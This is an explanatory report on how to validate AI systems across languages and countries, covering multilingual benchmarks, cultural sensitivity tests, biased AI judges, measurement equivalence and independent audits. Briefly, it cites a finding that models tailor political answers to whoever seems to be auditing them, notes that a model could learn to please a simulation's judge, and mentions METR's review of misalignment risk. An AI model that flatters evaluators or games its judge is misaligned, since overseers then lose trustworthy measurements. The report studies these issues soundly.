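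The models solved nearly all of the easiest puzzles and failed on the hardest in every language. Gaps appeared at intermediate difficulty, where accuracy usually declined more slowly in English. The table shows English's largest lead at any difficulty level in the rooms-and-keys puzzle, in percentage points. Figures in parentheses could easily be due to chance, and a minus sign means the other language did better.

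| Model | Hindi | Tamil | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 43 | 48 | 28 |
| GLM-5.1 | 23 | 44 | (−7) | (6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | (2) | 22 | (5) | 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | (4) | 13 | (1) |

No language was reliably the weakest. GLM-5.1 scored 44 points lower in Tamil than in English, while Gemma 4 scored roughly the same in both. The task mattered as much as the model. Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear gap in any language on a version of the puzzle in which each key might lead to either of two rooms. English had a statistically significant lead in 58 of the 120 combinations of model, puzzle and language, and was significantly behind in only one. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored up to 25 points higher in Chinese than in English when finding the shortest chain of friends between two people.

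Translation errors are an unlikely explanation for the gaps, because a badly translated puzzle should cause mistakes even when it is short. The researchers also translated templates from some of the weakest languages back into English, and the models did about as well on these as on the original English. But the puzzles still mixed languages, because the instructions for formatting the answer stayed in English. Some languages also need more tokens, the small units into which models split text, and this makes a long puzzle even longer. A preliminary look found no clear link between token use and the gaps.

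These are also worst-case figures, measured at the difficulty that separated the languages most. At that difficulty, the rooms-and-keys puzzle had between 32 and about 2,000 rooms for most of the models, so an assistant that answers questions about opening hours may never be given a task hard enough to show a gap. But a vendor that tests only simple questions can't assume its product will do equally well in Hindi when a customer disputes several partial refunds on one order.

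### When the questions change with the country

Much larger gaps can appear when each country gets its own questions, and they are harder to interpret. Kim, Gil and colleagues (2026), in *EuraGovExam*, collected more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions from civil service exams in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, India and the European Union. They showed 28 models a scanned image of each question. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.1% on Taiwan's exams and 31.3% on Japan's. (Another table in the paper gives 97.5% and 29.6%.)

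On the same Japanese questions, Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 87.5%, so the problem with Gemini 3 Pro was not a general limit of AI models.

Page layout may be one cause. Japanese exams can contain vertical text, several scripts and small pronunciation guides beside the characters, and Kim and colleagues think models struggle to read such pages. If they are right, the same model might do well when a customer types Japanese into a chat window.

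The marking may also have affected the scores. A model had to end with its answer in an exact format, within a fixed length, and the scoring program marked missing or misformatted answers as wrong. Random guessing would earn about 24%, yet several models scored below 15%, which suggests that many of their replies did not count as valid answers. Gemini 3 Pro could have had a similar problem on the Japanese pages. A count of invalid answers for each country would help show whether it did.

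The exams also differ in subject and difficulty. GPT-5 scored 94.8% on Taiwan's questions but 68.4% on India's, and 30 of the 50 questions that every model got wrong were Indian. The models may be weaker on Indian material, or India may set harder exams. Kim and colleagues found that the variance in scores between regions was about 2.5 times the variance between subjects, but the regional variance includes the effects of script, layout and exam difficulty as well as language.

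### Noticing a local custom

A model can read a language well and still give advice that offends people. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice a cultural problem that the user hasn't mentioned. It covers 20 sensitive customs or laws in each of ten countries, with five everyday requests written around each one. For example, many people in Türkiye consider it disrespectful to throw bread away, so a user might ask for help with a larger plan that includes throwing out bread. Two native speakers from each country helped select the final requests.

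The cultural sensitivity rate is the share of relevant replies in which the model recognises the hidden problem. Replies that misunderstand the whole request are irrelevant, so they don't affect the rate. The table compares this rate with accuracy on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test that used the same 500 questions in every language. The figures are averages for ten leading models.

| Country and language | Knowledge test | Cultural sensitivity |
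|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 89.2% | 69.5% |
| Spain, Spanish | 87.7% | 47.2% |
| UAE, Arabic | 84.7% | 44.1% |
| South Korea, Korean | 84.4% | 59.8% |
| India, Hindi | 84.9% | 37.7% |
| Türkiye, Turkish | 84.5% | 38.5% |

Spanish was only 1.5 points behind English on the knowledge test but more than 22 points behind on cultural sensitivity. Korean had the lowest knowledge score of the ten languages and the second-highest sensitivity rate. A Spanish buyer shown only the 87.7% knowledge score would learn almost nothing about how often the vendor's product recognizes a Spanish custom.

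The knowledge test has some predictive value. Across 100 combinations of model and language, the two scores had a strong correlation of 0.84, partly because some models do better than others at both. When Choi and colleagues removed the average differences between models and between languages, the correlation fell to 0.23. A knowledge score may therefore help a buyer rule out a weak model, but it does little to predict where a particular model will have unusual trouble with local customs.

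Choi and colleagues warn that their study design cannot separate the effects of language and country, because each country appears with only one language. The models might have missed Spanish customs because the requests were in Spanish, because they contain less information about Spain, or because the chosen customs were more obscure than the American ones. The researchers plan to test Spain alongside Mexico and Argentina, which would help separate these explanations.

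For seven of the countries, the study tested requests in both the local language and English. The average sensitivity rate was about 47.5% either way. In Spain, France and Germany, the models did 0.9 to 6.3 points better in the local language, while in Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan they did 1.3 to 4.2 points better in English. One possible reason is that English-language writing, such as travel guides, explains Asian customs to outsiders more often than local writing does. These differences are small compared with the 32-point gap between the United States and India, so the language of the request probably explains only a little of that gap.

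The models also failed to mention some problems that they could identify when asked directly. When the researchers asked short questions that centred on the problem, the ten models identified it 83.2% of the time, compared with 49.9% when it was a detail in a longer request. Grok 4.20 fell from 83.9% to 25.4%, while GPT-5.4 fell from almost the same score to 64.4%. The longer requests differed in other ways too, so distraction may not fully explain the drop. Still, a vendor that tests its model with direct questions about etiquette will probably overestimate how often the model warns a customer who hasn't asked.

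Every request in this part of the test contained a problem, so a model could get a high sensitivity rate by lecturing users about etiquette at every opportunity. The test also relied on an automated judge, which agreed with native speakers on 87.6% of 350 replies. Those replies covered only seven of the ten countries, leaving out France, Indonesia and Türkiye.

Buying a model built for the local market may not solve the problem. Choi and colleagues tested 27 models designed for particular countries or languages, and most recognised fewer than 15% of the hidden problems. The best, a Korean model called EXAONE-236B, reached 30%, while the ten leading models averaged almost 60% on the same Korean requests. Many of the local models were much smaller, and larger ones tended to do better, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from specialising in a language.

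### Help over a whole conversation

In real use, a customer may reveal the relevant details only gradually. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates this by having an AI model play a user who wants practical help. It covers ten regions of East and Southeast Asia and 58 groups within them, since a country's average can hide differences between, say, religious communities. It tested 18 models in 14,610 simulated conversations, some in English and some in local languages. GPT-5 mini gave the best help overall.

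In one conversation, a simulated Malaysian Chinese father wants to hold a tea ceremony at a hotel before his child's wedding. He reveals his family's plans a little at a time. The assistant sees only the conversation, while an AI judge also has a list of taboos, safety risks and signs of success. One sign of failure is overlooking the conflict between the ritual and the hotel's safety rules.

The assistant first gave a checklist of things to get in writing but missed the fire risk from incense, which the father later pointed out. It then suggested how to raise the matter with the manager. The judge gave it 5 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness. Those scores may be fair for the whole conversation, but a less careful user might never have mentioned the fire risk.

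Simulated users make it practical to run thousands of conversations, but they may be more patient or easier to understand than real ones. An AI model may also play a "Malaysian Chinese father" as a stereotype. Tan and colleagues compared the AI judge with human raters and consider it an adequate substitute. This makes the scores more credible but doesn't show that the simulated users behave like real customers.

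The study also suggests that training can reduce cultural mistakes. The researchers trained models on 27,860 of their best simulated conversations, in which the assistant had access to the hidden information. The models then gave better help in the simulation and did better on separate tests of cultural knowledge and safety. The improvement on the separate tests matters because a model could do better in the simulation just by learning which responses the judge scores highly.

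### Newer versions are not always better

Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam questions from Taiwan and the European Union, but it scored 56 points lower on the Japanese ones. The same upgrade could have satisfied a customer in Taipei and made the product unusable for one in Osaka. These results are a reason to check when a vendor says that a newer version has closed the performance gap.

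Older test material can also make a gap look smaller. Da Silva and Eicher found an average drop of 0.076 on articles that the models might have seen during training and 0.086 on newer ones. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but a model could plausibly rely less on the text provided if it had already seen it in training. To show that a gap is shrinking, a vendor would need to test the old and new versions on the same fresh material, with the same settings, and report each language separately.

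## What would show that a system works across cultures?

A vendor that tests every language separately still has to say what the results are meant to show, because "works across cultures" can mean at least four things that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People use it in many countries | Counts of active users in each country | Many of them may get poor answers |
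| It handles many languages | A test in each language, marked by fluent speakers against a minimum score set in advance | It may do far better in some languages than in others |
| It performs equally well by one standard | Similar tasks and users in each country, and scores that mean the same thing | The standard may suit some countries badly |
| It meets each community's own standard | Local people who decide what a good answer is and judge the results | Nobody can directly compare one country's score with another's |

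Use in many countries doesn't show that a system works across cultures. An assistant with customers in 60 countries may mostly serve office workers who write to it in English. A vendor may still be tempted to offer wide use as proof, because it can document that use from its logs alone.

Evidence that a system works in many languages doesn't show that it works across cultures. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and concludes that a model's language coverage and cultural competence often diverge. One of those papers found that skill in many languages did not reliably predict how well a model matched local values.

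The two most demanding claims can conflict. Suppose a bank's assistant turns down loan requests in one blunt sentence. If the vendor's standard is clarity, the assistant may score equally well in every country, yet customers in some countries may find it rude. If the vendor softens the wording in those countries, customers there will be happier, but the clarity score may fall.

Applying a single standard across cultures also means choosing whose standard to use. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) tests whether AI models lean towards the Chinese government. One sign of a lean is that a reply describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Readers in Beijing may reject that standard, but they can see what it is. A vendor that calls its standard only "quality" has also chosen a perspective, but hasn't disclosed it.

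### When the same score means different things

To claim equal performance, a vendor needs measurement equivalence, which means that a given score reflects the same true level in each country. Statisticians often write a score as

score = τ + λ × true level + error

- The true level is the quality of interest, such as how satisfied a customer really is.
- τ (tau) is the score that goes with a true level of zero. It is higher where people rate generously.
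- λ (lambda) is how much the score rises when the true level rises by one.
- The error is random variation, which mostly averages out over many customers.

Suppose customers in two countries are equally satisfied, with a true level of 4.0, and λ is 1 in both. If τ is 0.5 in the first country and 0.1 in the second, the average ratings will be 4.5 and 4.1. The whole difference comes from how people use the scale, so collecting more ratings won't remove it. The vendor will wrongly think it has a problem in the second country.

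A difference in λ distorts comparisons of change. Suppose an update raises true satisfaction by one point in two countries, but λ is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Ratings will rise by one point in the first country and half a point in the second, so the update will seem to have helped the second country's customers half as much. A vendor can compare improvements between countries if λ is the same in each, but to compare averages it needs τ to be the same as well.

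Customer ratings alone can't show whether an AI system performs better in one country or customers there rate more generously. To check, the vendor could ask customers in both countries to rate the same few recorded conversations, carefully translated. If customers in one country consistently rate them 0.4 points higher, the vendor can subtract 0.4 from that country's ratings before comparing. This works only if both groups mean the same thing by good service. If one group values speed and the other courtesy, they may rate the recordings differently for good reasons, and subtracting the difference would hide a real disagreement. The vendor should then drop the claim of equal performance and test the system against each country's own standard.

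### Complaints, annotators and automated judges

Complaint counts can also mislead when people in one country are less likely to complain than people in another. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 customers have a serious problem in each of two countries. In the first country 20% of those customers complain, but in the second only 5% do, perhaps because the complaint form is in English. For every 10,000 customers, the vendor will receive 20 complaints from the first country and 5 from the second, so serious problems will seem four times as common in the first country even though the rates are the same.

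Annotators, the people who label test data, can also disagree more in some countries than in others. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 YouTube comments from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three local annotators in each country decided whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral. Their agreement on the second question (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.83 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.49 in Nigeria. The Nigerian annotators disagreed over phrases such as "man must hustle", which can describe how men live or prescribe how they should live.

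When no two annotators agreed on whether a reference was negative, positive or neutral, the researchers left the comment out of that part of the test. Of the 362 comments left out, 306 were Nigerian, so Nigeria's test lost many of its hardest cases. That may be one reason why the best classifier scored highest on Nigerian comments, a result that Koch and colleagues treat with caution.

AI judges can score the same answer differently depending on its language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages. For the four judges that used a scale from 1 to 5, average scores varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Answers in Hindi and Hebrew scored especially high, while those in Italian, French and Spanish scored low. With one pass mark for every language, another judge accepted 23% of the English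 answers in a safety test and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

The usual check on a judge, asking it which of two answers in the same language is better, would not reveal this. The judges were usually right more than 90% of the time on that task. Zhou and colleagues compare the judges to restaurant review sites. A rating of 3.5 on Tabelog, a Japanese site, can indicate an excellent restaurant, while a 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States may indicate an ordinary one, but both sites could still rank two restaurants in the same order.

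The judges tended to score most leniently in languages with little digital text, where AI products usually do worse. A vendor could therefore see equal scores in English and Hindi even though the product was worse in Hindi. Judges may also be less able to tell good answers from bad ones in some languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that they did this best in European languages, followed by Asian and then African ones. Most of these judges are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but the differences are a good reason to validate a judge separately in each language.

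### Translating a test does not make it local

Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, including US history and US law. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) extended it to 42 languages and asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 sampled questions from the original. They found that 28% of the sample required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Of those that required knowledge of Western culture, about three-quarters were about the United States.

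A question about US accounting translated into Yoruba tests whether a model knows US accounting in Yoruba. That knowledge could help a Nigerian exporter, but the test provides little evidence of whether the model can explain Nigerian taxes. Where the questions came from may also help explain why models' Global-MMLU scores in Spanish predicted so poorly whether they would notice a Spanish custom.

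Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on the whole sample, then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the rest. Some of that difference was inevitable because the rest made up 72% of the sample, so its ranking could hardly differ much from the overall one. The sensitive questions also came mainly from the humanities and social sciences, so some models may have moved up because they are good at those subjects. Reporting the two parts separately, as Singh and colleagues advise, is still sensible because a buyer can then see which kind of knowledge a score reflects.

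Translation can change how hard a question is, even when the question has no cultural content. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 fairly small models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and part of Global-MMLU in seven. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, they found that 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the Global-MMLU questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

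Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, and testers can often deal with it by retranslating or removing the affected questions. But the method compares each question with others whose difficulty seems stable. If a clumsy translation made every question harder by the same amount, the method would attribute the difference to the language rather than the translation. People who know both languages would then need to read the test carefully, as with any translation. This matters especially for opinion surveys, since *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) warns that machine translation can change the position a statement expresses.

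Local people can write the questions instead. Bagheri Nezhad describes a Danish project that found automatically translated data inadequate for testing cultural awareness, and found that data from native speakers made automatic scoring more useful. But scores on local tests are hard to compare across countries. If an assistant scores 80% on questions written in Denmark and 75% on questions written in Kenya, the Kenyan questions may be harder. A vendor claiming both equal performance and local suitability therefore needs two sets of questions in each country, one shared and one local.

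### Carrying a result to a new country

Testing in every country is expensive, so a vendor may want to predict how its product will do somewhere new. Re-weighting sometimes makes this possible. The vendor measures accuracy for each group of users it already has, then averages the results using the new country's mix of groups:

predicted accuracy = sum of (group's share in the new country × accuracy for that group)

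Suppose an English-language assistant is 92% accurate for fluent English speakers and 70% accurate for less fluent ones. In the vendor's home market, 90% of customers are fluent, so overall accuracy is 89.8%. In the new country, only 30% are fluent, so the predicted accuracy is 0.3 × 92 + 0.7 × 70, or 76.6%.

This prediction is right only if the countries have no relevant difference besides fluency. If customers in the new country also ask about local tax rules that the assistant doesn't know, accuracy for the less fluent group might be 60%, and overall accuracy would fall to 69.6%. The vendor can add tax questions to the calculation only if it has already seen enough of them.

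The vendor must also have observed a reasonable number of customers in each group. If the 70% figure came from only 50 less fluent customers at home, that group alone would give the prediction a margin of error of about nine percentage points, because less fluent customers make up 70% of the new market.

Re-weighting can't estimate accuracy for a language absent from the data. If 40% of the new customers write in Amharic and the vendor has never tested Amharic, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 46% to 86%, even if the predicted 76.6% is right for everyone else. The vendor could guess from a related language, but a model's weakest language can change with the task, as in the uneven results for Hindi, Tamil and Japanese. A trial with a few hundred Amharic speakers would be much better evidence.

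### Leaving one country out

A vendor can check how well its results carry over to a new country by leaving one of its current countries out of the training data and testing the system on that country. Koch and colleagues did this with their YouTube comments. They trained a small classifier called SetFit in three ways and tested it each time on comments it had not seen. They measured performance with macro-F1, which is higher when the classifier finds more of each category's comments and wrongly includes fewer others. A perfect score is 1.

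| Where the training comments came from | Does the comment refer to gender? | Is the reference negative, positive or neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| The same country as the test | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| All three countries | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Only the other two countries | 0.75 | 0.47 |

A shortage of data can't explain the drop in the bottom row, because the classifier trained on two other countries had 6,400 comments, while the one trained on the same country had about 2,560 and did much better. The ability to find references to gender carried over between countries fairly well, perhaps because words such as "woman" are easy to spot, but the ability to judge what a comment implied about gender did not.

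Differences between the annotators may account for part of the drop. Each country had its own three annotators, so a classifier trained on Indian and Kenyan labels would score lower in Nigeria if the Nigerian annotators drew the line between "neutral" and "positive" differently. The researchers could estimate this effect by having each group label some comments from the other countries, although the annotators might misunderstand the slang.

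Other AI systems may lose less performance in a new country. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given instructions but no labelled examples, scored 0.84 on the first question and 0.64 on the second. It easily beat the classifier trained without data from the country and came close to the one trained with it. GPT-5.4's original training may have included plenty of Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian text, so its scores don't show how well it would work in a country missing from its training data. But a vendor that builds on such a model may need less local data than one that trains a small classifier.

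A vendor with customers in six countries could test its predictions the same way, by predicting accuracy in each country from the other five and comparing the prediction with the actual figure. If the errors ranged from 2 to 11 percentage points, the vendor shouldn't promise that its prediction for a seventh country is within 3 points. The error there might even exceed 11 points, because companies often expand first into countries that resemble their home market, and the seventh may resemble it less.

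### Comparing a model with local people

A vendor that claims to meet local standards needs to know what those standards are. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tried using data from local people as the baseline. They told six AI models to act as a hiring manager who had just decided to hire "Candidate A". They gave the models only the candidate's sex, then had them rate the candidate on a 100-item personality questionnaire. They repeated this 400 times for each sex in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese.

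They looked mainly at emotionality, which covers traits such as anxiety and sentimentality. For each model and language, they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the average ratings of women and men, divided by the typical spread of the ratings. They compared the result with the difference in how women and men described themselves in an earlier survey of 48 countries. The survey did not cover mainland China, so they used Hong Kong instead.

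| Model and language | Model's d | Local people's d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, English | 1.49 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| Claude, Korean | 2.04 | 0.41 | 5.0 |
| GPT, English | 1.76 | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| GPT, Korean | 0.93 | 0.41 | 2.3 |
| Syn-Pro (built for Japan), Japanese | 0.54 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.2 |

A vendor could use the two results for GPT to say that its product was better or worse in Korea, depending on the standard. Judged by the same standard in both languages, GPT stereotyped less in Korean (0.93) than in English (1.76). But it was further from the local baseline in Korean, because Korean women and men describe themselves as much more alike than American women and men do.

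The comparison has a serious weakness, which Choi, Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. The people in the survey described themselves, while the models described a stranger they knew almost nothing about. Koreans guessing a stranger's personality from sex alone might also exaggerate the difference between men and women. The spread in the survey also comes from variation among people, whereas the spread for each model comes from variation among its repeated answers. Claude's ratio of 5.0 is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't mean that Claude is five times as biased as a Korean manager. Korean managers filling in the same questionnaire about Candidate A would provide a fairer baseline.

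Matching local people may also be the wrong goal. DeepSeek's 0.11 in Chinese was far below the human baseline, but an employer who wants candidates judged as individuals would prefer it to a perfect match. Choi, Ahn and colleagues present their categories as descriptions and don't rank the models. For a hiring tool, zero seems the better target, and the human baseline is more useful for showing how far off a model is.

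The overall score can also match when its components don't. Syn-Pro came close to the Japanese figure partly because it exaggerated the difference in sentimentality (0.63, compared with 0.39 among people) and understated the difference in fearfulness (0.26, compared with 0.41). A vendor that reported only the overall score could have called this model culturally accurate.

### OpenAI's estimate of political bias

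In October 2025 OpenAI published a claim that raises most of these problems. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased from five political angles. An automated judge, GPT-5 thinking, looked for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
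- covering one side more than another
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias.

The company said that bias can vary across languages and cultures, and that it had started with a detailed evaluation of US English. It took the topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. It also said that, in early results, the main kinds of bias were consistent across regions, "suggesting our evaluation framework generalizes globally".

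OpenAI had good reasons for much of this. It wanted to test open-ended conversations, because multiple-choice political quizzes cover only a small part of what people ask. Starting with one country also let it refine its definitions before testing elsewhere. The five kinds of bias, such as presenting only one side of an argument, can occur in any country.

Finding the same kinds of bias everywhere is weaker evidence than finding the same amount, or showing that the judge detects bias equally well everywhere. Judging one of these kinds, one-sided coverage, also takes local knowledge. OpenAI counts it as bias where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and countries differ on which viewpoints those are. For example, abolishing the monarchy is a political issue in Britain but barely comes up in the United States.

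The 0.01% figure doesn't resolve this, because it covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. If 0.5% of responses dealt with politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political response in 50 was biased. The overall rate can also be low when bias is concentrated in one language. If 0.9% of responses were biased in a language that makes up 1% of ChatGPT's traffic, and none were biased in other languages, the overall rate would still be under 0.01%.

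Later studies by outsiders give OpenAI some support. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues and compared the results with the positions of Swedish parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that GPT mostly produced neutral and balanced texts. The comparison uses a local standard, but it covers only one country and tasks that researchers designed. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models treat politicians, countries and companies, found that language changed the size of the bias but not its direction. That fits OpenAI's view that the patterns are consistent, but it doesn't fit the assumption that one rate describes every language.

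Other results are less favourable. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a popular quiz, in English, Spanish and French. On the economic scale, which runs from −10 to 10, GPT-5.2 scored about 1.7 points further left in French than in English, but about the same in Spanish as in English. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and either of the other languages, although some of those models were nearly tied to begin with.

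The quiz explains some of this variation. Rephrasing the statements removed a shift of 2.1 points for the older GPT-3.5, and another quiz produced a different pattern. But 12 of the 13 clearest shifts between languages remained when Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a different translation. They also cite a study of five European languages that found very few differences. OpenAI could fairly object that the Political Compass is the kind of quiz it set out to improve on, and that a model's quiz answers don't show how it treats users. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) also reports that models partly adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking.

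A test built around American parties may also miss bias between countries. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports that chatbots were more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones. A model could do that and still treat Democrats and Republicans equally.

OpenAI could test its claim about other regions more directly. For each major language, it could publish how many political responses it examined and what share showed bias. People in several countries could write questions about their own politics, along with examples of fair answers. OpenAI could leave one of those countries out while revising its definitions, then check whether the definitions still worked there. In the American test, strongly worded liberal questions distorted the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones. Tests in Brazil or India could show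 whether left and right differ in the same way there.

The judge also needs checking, because it may miss more biased responses in Thai than in English. Judges can disagree even in English. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 re-marked 250 prompts from Anthropic's own political test, it sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them had failed to do what the user asked. OpenAI should have fluent speakers in each country check the judge's verdicts on political responses. Outsiders could recruit those speakers and write the local questions, but OpenAI would have to supply the conversations.

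## Who can validate independently, and under what rules?

A vendor can hire an outside firm to check its product and still control most of what the firm finds. To judge how independent a validation is, a buyer needs to know who chose the question, who holds the data, who ran the analysis, who paid, and who decides whether to publish.

A vendor might say its assistant answers 95% of bank customers' questions correctly. If the vendor chooses what to test, it can include questions about opening hours and leave out disputed payments. If it holds the data, it can hand over 500 conversations that went well. If it runs the analysis, it can drop "unclear" answers from the total. If it pays the auditor, the auditor may hesitate to write a harsh report, because the vendor could hire somebody else next year.

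A vendor that controls which results are published can mislead readers even when every test is honest. Suppose the assistant's true accuracy is 90%, and the vendor pays ten firms to test separate random samples of 100 conversations. By chance, the best of the ten results will typically be about 94%. If the vendor publishes only that one, readers will overestimate the assistant's accuracy, even though a careful firm ran a sound test.

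A validation can be useful without being fully independent. The insurance institute researchers who studied Waymo's crashes relied on mileage data that Waymo supplied, but chose their own questions and published their own results.

### Access and independence

The people with the best access are often the least independent. A vendor's staff can read every conversation, but their employer profits from a good result. University researchers can publish whatever they find but rarely see the logs. A bank that uses the vendor's assistant falls between the two. It knows whether its customers got their refunds, but the manager who bought the product may be reluctant to learn that it doesn't work.

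The table compares five working arrangements. The entries describe the usual case, and a contract can change most of them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the question | Who holds the data | Who runs the analysis | Who pays | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own test | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, if the contract allows |
| Academic study | Researchers | A hospital or public body, or the researchers | Researchers | Universities and funders | Researchers |
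| Paid auditor | Vendor | Vendor | Auditor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Licensed verification organisation, as proposed | The organisation, within official standards | Vendor and deployer, who must share it | The organisation | A fund that companies pay into | Official rules |
| Government test on withheld data | Government | Government | Government | Government | Government |

A buyer's best option is often to test the system in its own deployment. The test covers the buyer's customers, settings and version of the product, and the buyer can start without the vendor's help unless the contract bans testing. But one bank's result, for example, may not apply to another, and few banks have a reason to publish theirs.

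A paid auditor can see logs that university researchers can't, so the terms of the contract matter a lot. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls. The firm agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers may mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The report deserves even more suspicion if the same firm helped design the controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if buyers insisted on accreditation, but the example is still a fair description of what can go wrong.

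In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with privileges like those of employees. The evaluators will be able to examine models before release. Kalkar and colleagues add that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

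METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows what extra access can change. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

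If the contract lets the auditor publish an unfavourable opinion, readers will at least learn that there is a problem. But they can't examine the confidential logs to decide whether they agree.

Access alone isn't enough for independent validation (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). An auditor working in the vendor's office may learn little if the vendor chooses which conversations the auditor reads and allows only three days to read them. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have restricted what evaluators could see and demanded results at very short notice. The auditor would learn more with a random sample of all the logs, a question fixed in advance, and enough time to investigate unexpected results.

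### Eight eye-screening systems on the same patients

A British comparison of medical AI systems shows how outsiders can test commercial products without handing over private data. Diabetes can damage the retina, so England's health service regularly photographs the eyes of people with diabetes to catch the damage early. Trained staff grade the photographs, and several companies sell AI systems that could do some of the grading.

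Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 companies to submit their systems for the study *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), and eight took part. The researchers ran all eight systems on about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The software ran in a secure research environment and had no access to the human graders' verdicts.

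Of the cases that human graders thought might need treatment or closer attention, the eight systems caught between 83.7% and 98.7%. Among 1,000 such patients, the weakest system would miss 163 and the best would miss 13. All eight caught at least 95.8% of cases of the most advanced disease. False alarm rates varied much more between systems, so a clinic choosing between them would need to compare both detection and false alarm rates.

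About 39% of the patients were South Asian, 32% white and 17% Black, and the researchers found that the systems performed similarly across ethnic groups. This is much better evidence than a vendor's claim that its product works for everyone, because the researchers tested every system on the same large and varied group of patients. It doesn't show how well the systems would perform in another country, where clinics may use different cameras and patients may have other eye diseases.

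The researchers controlled the questions, the analysis and the publication, and the screening service supplied the images. The companies' main power was to decline to take part, and 17 did. A company that expected a poor result had more reason to decline, so the eight that took part may well be better than the rest of the market. The health service could reduce this problem by buying only from companies that agree to a test.

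The human grades were also an imperfect standard, because if a system spotted damage that the graders had missed, the study would count it as a false alarm. But a health service deciding whether software can take over some of its graders' work has good reason to compare the software with the graders.

### Face recognition tests on secret photographs

NIST has tested face recognition software for many years. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that the developers have never seen and so can't use for training. NIST then publishes the results under the developers' names, which prevents a company from suppressing a bad score.

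Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) used this method in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* to compare results across demographic groups. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. For many algorithms, the rate of false matches, in which the software identifies two different people as the same person, was 10 to 100 times as high in some groups as in others.

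With good-quality photographs, false matches were generally most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people from Eastern Europe. Some algorithms developed in China did not have this problem with East Asian faces. That suggests the training data may have been partly responsible, though the study did not test this directly.

Differences of this size matter even when every rate is low. Suppose a bank uses face recognition to unlock accounts, and an impostor has a one in 100,000 chance of getting into the account of a customer from one group. If the rate is 50 times as high for another group, the chance there is one in 2,000.

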